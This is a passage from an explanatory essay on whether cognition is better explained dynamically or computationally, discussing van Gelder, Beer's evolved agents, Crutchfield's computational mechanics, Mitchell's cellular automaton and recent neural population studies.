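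Using continuous quantities is unlikely to help. Bournez and colleagues proved that polynomial differential equations have no great advantage over Turing machines when we measure a computation by the length of its path. The limit applies equally to classical models, and van Rooij accepted that those models have serious difficulties of their own. She objected to treating self-organisation as a solution without showing that it works fast enough.

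Dynamicists could answer her by showing that the problems people solve have helpful structure. For example, suppose the guests arrive one at a time and none of them dislikes more than two of the people already seated. The people a new guest dislikes occupy at most two of the three tables, so each new guest can find a table without a clash, and nobody has to move or plan ahead. People may also accept arrangements that are just good enough. Either answer would make the dynamicists' explanation more specific by predicting which problems people should find hard.

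### Thinking about what isn't there

In 1994 Clark and the philosopher Josefa Toribio argued that critics of representation had chosen favourable examples. The governor and the simple robots of the time respond to things that are continuously present. Clark and Toribio called other problems "representation-hungry". Some involve things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible, such as next year's holiday or a move nobody has made yet. Others require people to respond in the same way to things that have little physically in common. Judging parity is an example, since a row of five gears and a branching arrangement of seven may look quite different, but both have an odd number of gears.

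Clark and Toribio's argument is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to explain planning without representations. Van Gelder's 1998 hypothesis avoids this difficulty because it allows representations. The argument also doesn't show that representations must be symbols. A pair of numbers like (3, 1) could represent John and Mary in their absence just as well as a sentence could.

The philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson go further than Clark and Toribio towards the classical view. They think people have structured representations, but doubt that any program could capture how one thought leads to another. Someone planning a dinner, for example, may need to remember that a guest is allergic to nuts, that the bridge is closed or that two friends have quarrelled. Almost anything a person knows could turn out to be relevant, and Horgan and Tienson doubt that programmable rules could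 specify in advance what will be.

They describe the mind at three levels: psychological, mathematical and physical. In a classical theory, the mathematical level consists of rules for manipulating symbols, whereas in theirs it is a landscape of attractors in a state space. One of their examples is a network that learns to distinguish underwater mines from rocks by their sonar echoes. Training reshapes the landscape until echoes from rocks lead to one attractor and echoes from mines to another. To explain why the network succeeds, we need to know both the shape of the landscape and which points on it stand for which echoes.

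A network like this usually runs on a digital computer, which follows an algorithm. Horgan and Tienson can accept that, because they deny only that there are programmable rules stated in terms of beliefs, desires and other psychological states. Their argument is weaker on another point, because our failure to write such rules might mean only that they are very complicated, not that there are none. But Horgan and Tienson are consistent, since they also doubt that a few equations relating psychological quantities, like those of decision field theory, will cover human thinking in general. Van Gelder replied that his hypothesis had never required this and was close to their own.

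### Arithmetic in the head

Mental arithmetic was the exception van Gelder was most willing to consider, but he warned against relying on how it feels. Seeming to see and manipulate digits in the mind's eye doesn't show that the underlying process manipulates symbols, just as imagining the Eiffel Tower doesn't put the tower, or even a picture of it, inside anyone's head.

An earlier paper, van Gelder's *The Proper Treatment of Cognition* (1992), gives a better reason to expect an exception. Van Gelder points out that each step of a Turing machine depends on very few of the variables and changes at most three of them, however long the tape is. A designer can therefore control complicated behaviour by putting simple local operations in order. Written multiplication works in the same way. To multiply 37 by 24, a pupil starts with 7 × 4, writes 8 and carries 2, ignoring the other digits. In that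 paper van Gelder counted computational systems as a special kind of dynamical system, so arithmetic wouldn't have been an exception to the broadest version of his view. It became one in 1998, when he adopted the narrower definition.

Even so, some parts of mental arithmetic don't look like following an algorithm. Adults who get a simple multiplication wrong often give the right answer to a neighbouring problem, such as 24 or 32 for 7 × 4. We would expect this if similar problems competed in memory, as the options do in decision field theory. A classical theorist could explain the same errors as faulty table lookup, but would have to add that the fault usually leads to a nearby entry. Carrying the 2 is different, because the pupil must remember an exact digit and add it at the right step. Multiplying 37 by 24 may therefore involve both graded competition and symbol manipulation.

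## Can one system have both a dynamical and a computational explanation?

In mental arithmetic, graded and symbolic processes might handle different steps. Some researchers go further and think a single process can have both a correct dynamical explanation and a correct computational one. This is hard to check in people, since nobody can record everything that happens in a brain. It's easier with simulated animals that have only a few neurons, because researchers know every variable and every equation.

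### Circles and diamonds

Beer has bred simulated animals of this kind since the 1990s. He calls their behaviour "minimally cognitive", meaning that it's about the simplest behaviour that raises interesting questions about cognition. The agent he analysed in 2003 slides left and right along the bottom of a flat world while objects fall towards it, and it has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Seven sensors, which fan out upwards, measure the distance to the object. They feed five interconnected neurons, which drive two motors. Each neuron has a state, s, that changes according to

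τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(sⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ

Without input, a neuron's state returns to zero at a speed that depends on τ. Other neurons raise or lower it through connections of strength w, and the sensors add input I. The function σ turns a neuron's state into an output between 0 and 1, and θ determines how high the state must be for the output to rise.

A program, rather than Beer, set the strengths of the connections. It started with random networks, kept the ones that did best, made slightly altered copies of them and repeated this for many generations. Beer therefore had to find out afterwards how the successful agent did the task.

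The agent first moved underneath the object, then swept from side to side beneath it, and finally either stayed there or moved away. When Beer swapped a circle for a diamond during the fall, the result depended on how far the object had already fallen, and the agent committed to a response gradually. Beer explained the behaviour by how the network, the body and the falling object continually influenced one another. A classical designer might instead have given the agent a circle detector and a rule for acting on its output.

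Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, argue that models like Beer's can be explanatory. They also discuss active materials, which can do some things that researchers had expected to require internal representations. If a material can do something without representations, the same behaviour in an animal isn't good evidence that the animal has them. The circles and diamonds task is open to this objection because the object stays in view while the agent decides. A task that depends on something no longer in view is harder to explain without memory.

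### One agent, two analyses

Beer and Paul Williams evolved agents for a task of that kind. One object falls, and then a second. The agent has to catch the second if it is smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise, so the size of the first object has to make some lasting difference to the agent. In 2015 they published two analyses of how one agent did this.

For the dynamical analysis, they followed the states of the agent's neurons through many trials. Early in the second object's fall, every path headed towards the same attractor. Later there were two attractors, one leading to a catch and the other to avoidance, and the paths separated into two bundles. The split was a bifurcation like the one in the choice equation, but the attractors also kept moving because the agent's sensory input changed as the object fell.

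For the other analysis, they used mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If S is the size of the first object and N is the state of a neuron, then

I(S; N) = H(S) − H(S | N)

Here H(S) is our uncertainty about the size, and H(S | N) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the neuron's state. If there are four equally likely sizes, the initial uncertainty is 2 bits. A neuron whose state is different for each size carries 2 bits of information about size, while one whose state is 0.3 for the two smaller sizes and 0.7 for the two larger ones carries 1 bit. Beer and Williams calculated this information for each neuron at each moment, so they could trace where the information about the first object went and which neurons still held it after the object had gone.

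The two analyses place the decision at the same time. One neuron carried the most information about which object was larger while the "catch" and "avoid" paths were furthest apart. But neither analysis could replace the other. The path of a neuron's state through one trial doesn't show which of its features depend on the first object's size. The mutual information shows this dependence, but it doesn't explain what pushes the state towards one attractor or the other.

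In a 2022 discussion of this work, Weinberger and Colin Allen point out that the information analysis isn't just the dynamical one with less detail. A path belongs to a single trial, whereas mutual information depends on comparing trials. If a neuron ends one trial at 0.7, we can't tell how much information it carries without knowing where it ends up for other sizes.

Beer, in *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, calls the two theories "distinct mathematical lenses" and thinks we should ask what each reveals, not which one is right. He also reports that the agents evolved quite different strategies for the task, some of which depended strongly on the agent's body and others hardly at all. An agent could, for instance, store the size of the first object as its own position on the floor, which someone who measured only its neurons would miss.

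But a system can carry information without computing. Researchers found that networks optimised for this task and random networks that couldn't do it had similar amounts of predictive information, which measures how much a system's past reveals about its future. So a large amount of information doesn't show that a system is doing anything useful with it. Beer and Williams's agent does use its information, since it makes the right choices, but their analysis didn't identify an algorithm. Computation also requires states that follow one another by a rule.

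### Holding a quantity still

Weinberger and Allen think philosophers have paid too much attention to the fact that dynamical systems change continuously and influence one another. Watt's governor and Beer's agents have both features, but only the agents do anything like remembering or deciding. They think we learn more by noticing which quantities a modeller treats as fixed and which as changing.

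In the equation for the governor's arms, for example, the engine's speed appears as a fixed number, although the arms control that speed through the valve. Modellers hold the speed constant to find where the arms are heading, then let it vary to see how they actually move. Beer and Williams call this a quasistatic approximation and used it to find the attractors in their agent.

The choice equation shows why we need both steps. Suppose a person has settled on the left, at x = −1, when strong evidence arrives for the right, with h = 0.5. If we hold h at 0.5, the only attractor is on the right, but x takes about 5 units of time to rise from −1 to 0. If the evidence disappears after 6 units, the person ends up on the right. If it disappears after only 3, x gets to about −0.48 and then returns to −1. Holding h fixed shows us which way x is being pushed, and letting h change shows us whether x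 passes 0 before the evidence disappears.

Weinberger and Allen argue that these snapshots show much more about the agents than about the governor. The governor always moves towards a single resting angle, and its distance from that angle doesn't show whether the load increased or the fire burned low. An agent with several attractors can be near different ones depending on its history, so its position can serve as a record of what has happened to it.

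They illustrate this with another of Beer's projects, published with Phattanasri and Chiel in 2007. Simulated agents encountered two smells and two kinds of food, and had to open their mouths only for the edible kind. Each smell predicted one kind of food, but the pairing reversed without warning, so an agent had to relearn it from the good or bad effects of what it ate. The simplest successful agents had three neurons.

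The researchers first held each input fixed to find the attractors. They then let the agent behave normally and recorded the state of its neurons at the end of each smell, reward or punishment. These states fell into separate clusters. The researchers treated each cluster as a single state and listed which cluster followed which after each input, which gave them the table of a finite automaton. The automaton had two cycles, one for each pairing of smell and food, and an unpleasant meal could move the agent from one cycle to the other.

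Van Gelder argued that any division of the governor's changes into separate operations would be arbitrary. Weinberger and Allen accept that this may be true of the governor but deny that it follows for every system with smooth equations. The division into clusters isn't arbitrary, because it matches attractors that the researchers can find without assuming an automaton.

Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer wrote that the automaton only summarised the circuit's normal operation, yet they also described the circuit as implementing it. The choice equation shows how both could be true. If evidence always arrives in bursts of 6 units with long gaps between them, a table with two states, "left" and "right", predicts every outcome. But a single burst of 3 units leaves a person on the left where they are, and a second one starting 0.2 units after the first ends moves them to the right. The two-state table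 can't predict this, because the person is on the left at the start of both bursts. Electronic memory has the same weakness, but we still say that a cell stores a bit, because engineers make sure the pulses are long enough. So a system can really implement an automaton that works only for normal inputs, as long as we know what counts as normal.

### Finding memory in a record

The physicist James Crutchfield developed a more general way to find computational structure in a system's behaviour, which he calls computational mechanics. It starts with a record of the system's behaviour and groups together pasts that lead to exactly the same predictions about the future. Each group is called a causal state. The causal states, together with the probabilities of moving between them, form the smallest machine that predicts the system as well as possible. Crutchfield measures this machine's memory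 by the entropy of its causal states, which he calls the statistical complexity.

For example, suppose a quantity x lies between 0 and 1 and changes in steps. If x is below 1/3, it doubles. If x is between 1/3 and 2/3, it increases by 1/3. If x is 2/3 or more, it becomes 2x − 4/3. At each step, we write down a 0 if x is below 1/3 and a 1 otherwise. Starting from 0.2, x goes to 0.4, 0.73, 0.13, 0.27, 0.53, 0.87 and then back to 0.4, and the record begins 0110011110.

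In this record, every run of 1s between two 0s has an even length. To predict the next symbol, we only need to know whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. If it is even, a 0 and a 1 are equally likely, and if it is odd, the next symbol must be a 1. So there are two causal states, even though x can take infinitely many values. The system typically spends two-thirds of its time in the "even" state and one-third in the "odd" one, which makes the statistical complexity about 0.92 bits. A fair coin is less predictable than this system, but its statistical complexity is zero because its past tosses don't help us predict the next one.

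The method doesn't find a small automaton in every system. If we apply it to the choice equation with random noise and record x exactly, each value of x is its own causal state, because only the current value matters for predicting what comes next.

One objection is that the causal states depend on what we choose to record. If we had recorded a 0 for values of x below 1/2, we might have found a different machine. Shalizi answers, in a January 2026 postscript to *Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, that some ways of grouping a system's states objectively allow more efficient predictions than others. But he adds that the symbols we find this way may not be the ones classical cognitive scientists believe in. Parts of our mental life may have no interesting symbolic description, and others may have one that is nothing like what psychologists imagined.

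Another difficulty is that efficient prediction may matter only to the observer. The sequence above keeps track of odd and even, but nothing uses the result. Crutchfield acknowledged in his 1998 commentary on van Gelder that a pattern must have a function within the system itself, independent of an outside observer's analysis. He considered this one of the main unsolved problems in developing a mathematical theory of cognition.

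### How a row of cells takes a vote

*A Complex-Systems Perspective on the "Computation vs. Dynamics" Debate in Cognitive Science* (Mitchell, 1998) describes a system whose patterns do have a function. It is a cellular automaton with 149 cells in a ring, each either white (0) or black (1). At each step, a table with 2⁷, or 128, entries determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its three neighbours on either side. The task is for all the cells to turn whichever colour was in the majority at the start.

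A program with a central memory could count the black cells. But in the automaton, each cell's next state depends on at most seven cells, and there is no central control. Mitchell and her colleagues used simulated evolution to search for good rule tables. One of the best got the right answer for about 80% of random starting patterns, which are the hardest kind because they usually have nearly equal numbers of black and white cells.

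The table first turns mostly black patches solid black and mostly white patches solid white. The boundaries between patches then determine the ring's final colour. In a ring with one white region of 60 cells and one black region of 89, one of the two boundaries stays where it is. At the other, a checkerboard of alternating colours appears and spreads by one cell per step in both directions. After 60 steps it has replaced the whole white region and reached the stationary boundary, while 29 black cells remain on the other side. The collision creates a new boundary, which moves fast enough to catch the far edge of the checkerboard, and the whole ring turns black.

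Mitchell calls these moving boundaries particles. In her view, they carry information about distant parts of the ring and combine it when they collide. Her group could predict from the particles alone how often an automaton would succeed and how long it would take.

Mitchell argues that a purely dynamical analysis would miss this. The ring has 2¹⁴⁹ possible states. Other researchers had proved for a similar automaton that the only attractors are all black and all white, but that doesn't explain how the ring reaches the right one, because the important events happen on the way there. A dynamicist could reply that the positions and speeds of the particles are also dynamical variables, and much simpler ones than the colours of 149 cells. Mitchell accepts that simpler dynamical descriptions exist, but says her group had to think about information to find a useful one. Her argument is stronger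 as a claim about explanation than about discovery. To explain why the ring usually gives the right answer, we have to mention that the time the checkerboard takes to cross a region depends on the region's size.

Van Gelder replied that commentators who took this approach hadn't yet produced models of cognition and tested them on data. Mitchell wouldn't have disagreed, since she presented the automaton as an aid to intuition and said it wasn't meant to model a cognitive system. But one example is enough to show that a system can need both kinds of explanation, whether or not it thinks.

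Mitchell also thought that van Gelder had focused on the wrong distinction. He had allowed that cognition might be non-digital computation, but she cared more about how information-processing patterns can arise without central control. She complained that theories of change often take such patterns for granted. Decision field theory, for instance, starts with preferences and shifts of attention and doesn't explain where they come from. Classical theories describe the structure of beliefs and concepts but often explain little about how that structure arises or what limits how it can change.

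### Computation by populations of neurons

Many neuroscientists now use dynamical and computational vocabulary together. They use "computation through neural population dynamics" to mean that a group of cells does a task through the way its activity changes over time. In an influential 2013 study by Valerio Mante and colleagues, two monkeys watched a field of coloured, moving dots. A cue indicated whether they should report the main direction of movement or the main colour and ignore the other.

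We might expect the brain to block the irrelevant feature before it reaches the areas that make the decision. But in about 1,400 recordings from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, Mante and colleagues found signals about both features. To find out how the area could ignore one of them, they trained an artificial recurrent network on the same task and analysed its dynamics. A simplified version needs three quantities: the choice p, the response to movement m, and the response to colour c. After a brief burst of evidence, they change according to

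dp/dt = am + bc
dm/dt = −m
dc/dt = −c

When m and c are zero, p stays wherever it is. The system therefore has a line of resting states instead of one or two separate attractors, and p can store a running total. Suppose a burst of movement raises m to 1. By the time the burst has faded, p has risen by a. If the cue for movement sets a to 1 and b to 0, the burst counts towards the choice. If the cue for colour sets a to 0 and b to 1, the same burst still enters the network and shows up in recordings, but it leaves p unchanged.

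This explanation is both computational and dynamical. Computationally, the network selects the relevant evidence and adds it up. The dynamical part explains how it does so and yields predictions that "select and add" doesn't. If the cue instead changed how the evidence enters, so that relevant bursts acted directly on p, then p would rise by 1 at once. In the version above, p has risen by only about 0.63 after one unit of time.

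Marino Pagan and colleagues used differences of this kind in a 2025 study of rats. Each rat heard a series of sound pulses and had to judge either which side most of them came from or whether most were high or low. The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, every network that can do the task combines three methods. It can change how its activity evolves, as in the simplified network, or change the incoming evidence in a way that affects the choice directly or indirectly. All the rats did the task well, but the mixture of methods differed from one rat to another. So animals that perform equally well, and that we could describe by the same algorithm, can still differ in their dynamics.

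In 2025, Christopher Langdon and Tatiana Engel reached a different conclusion from Mante's group about the monkeys. They reported that, in networks trained on the task, signals about the context suppressed the response to the irrelevant feature, and they found similar suppression in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. The dispute is about how the brain ignores information. That sounds like a question about computation, and both sides try to answer it by working out which activity affects which other activity.

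In another 2025 study, Thomas Luo and colleagues recorded from hundreds of neurons at a time in rats that listened to clicks on both sides and then turned towards the side with more of them. At first the clicks largely determined how the neurons' activity changed. Then the activity began to follow its own course, in a different direction. The researchers took this switch to be the moment the rat made up its mind, and they estimated when it happened on each trial. Only clicks before that moment influenced the rat's choice. The switch can be described computationally, as the rat no longer counting, or dynamically, as its state no longer being sensitive to the input.

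In a 2025 study, Emily Oby and colleagues tested whether monkeys could change the time course of their neural activity at will, since it might be just a by-product of whatever the brain is computing. The monkeys moved a cursor with the activity of about 90 single cells or small groups of cells in the motor cortex. They couldn't produce their usual sequence of activity in reverse, even when the researchers gave them a reason to. This suggests that the network itself limits the order in which patterns can follow one another, as a dynamical explanation requires.

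None of these studies supports classical computation in particular. A running total that can take any value is closer to analog computation, which van Gelder's 1998 hypothesis allows. Schöner offers a dynamical theory of the mind that describes neural populations with much the same mathematics. It treats attractors as representations and their loss of stability as the source of decisions and sequences of thoughts. The difference between his theory and accounts of computation through dynamics is partly one of vocabulary.

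### Are they explanations at different levels?

A common way to reconcile the two theories is to say that they describe different levels. Dietrich and Markman put computation at the higher level and the brain's dynamics at the lower one, as engineers do with a laptop's programs and voltages. Bermúdez put the dynamics at the higher level.

In the examples above, neither kind of explanation is always the lower-level one. Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer's agents follow smooth equations at the lower level and can be described as an automaton at the higher level. The order is reversed in Mitchell's ring of cells, where the cells meet van Gelder's requirements for a digital computer, but the particles above them have positions and speeds and compare two lengths by a kind of race. In other cases, both explanations are at the same level. Decision field theory and the running-total program that matches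 it describe the same preference, and neither is about smaller parts than the other.

The proposal also can't establish that there is a computational level. If a brain carries out an algorithm, its neurons must implement it, and both explanations are true. But assigning the algorithm to a level won't persuade a dynamicist who doubts that it exists. The equation for two wagging fingers already describes the behaviour at the level that interests psychologists, and there is no need to suppose a program above it. Dietrich and Markman's case for computation therefore depends on their argument about discrete units, not on the idea of levels.

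For the same reason, dynamicists can't use levels to show that computation is absent. Weinberger and Allen conclude that very little follows from being able to model a system in one framework or the other. They expect dynamical models to explain how computational systems work, not to replace computational models.

The proposal becomes useful when someone specifies what the computational level contains. For the Tower of Hanoi, a classical theorist could predict that activity in some population of neurons will fall into separate clusters, one for each subgoal. The theorist could also predict that a solver's next move will depend on which cluster the activity is in and not on where it is within the cluster. Pushing the activity from one cluster into another should then make the solver pursue the wrong subgoal. If position within a cluster also affected the move, the list of subgoals would at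 best approximate the solver's dynamics.
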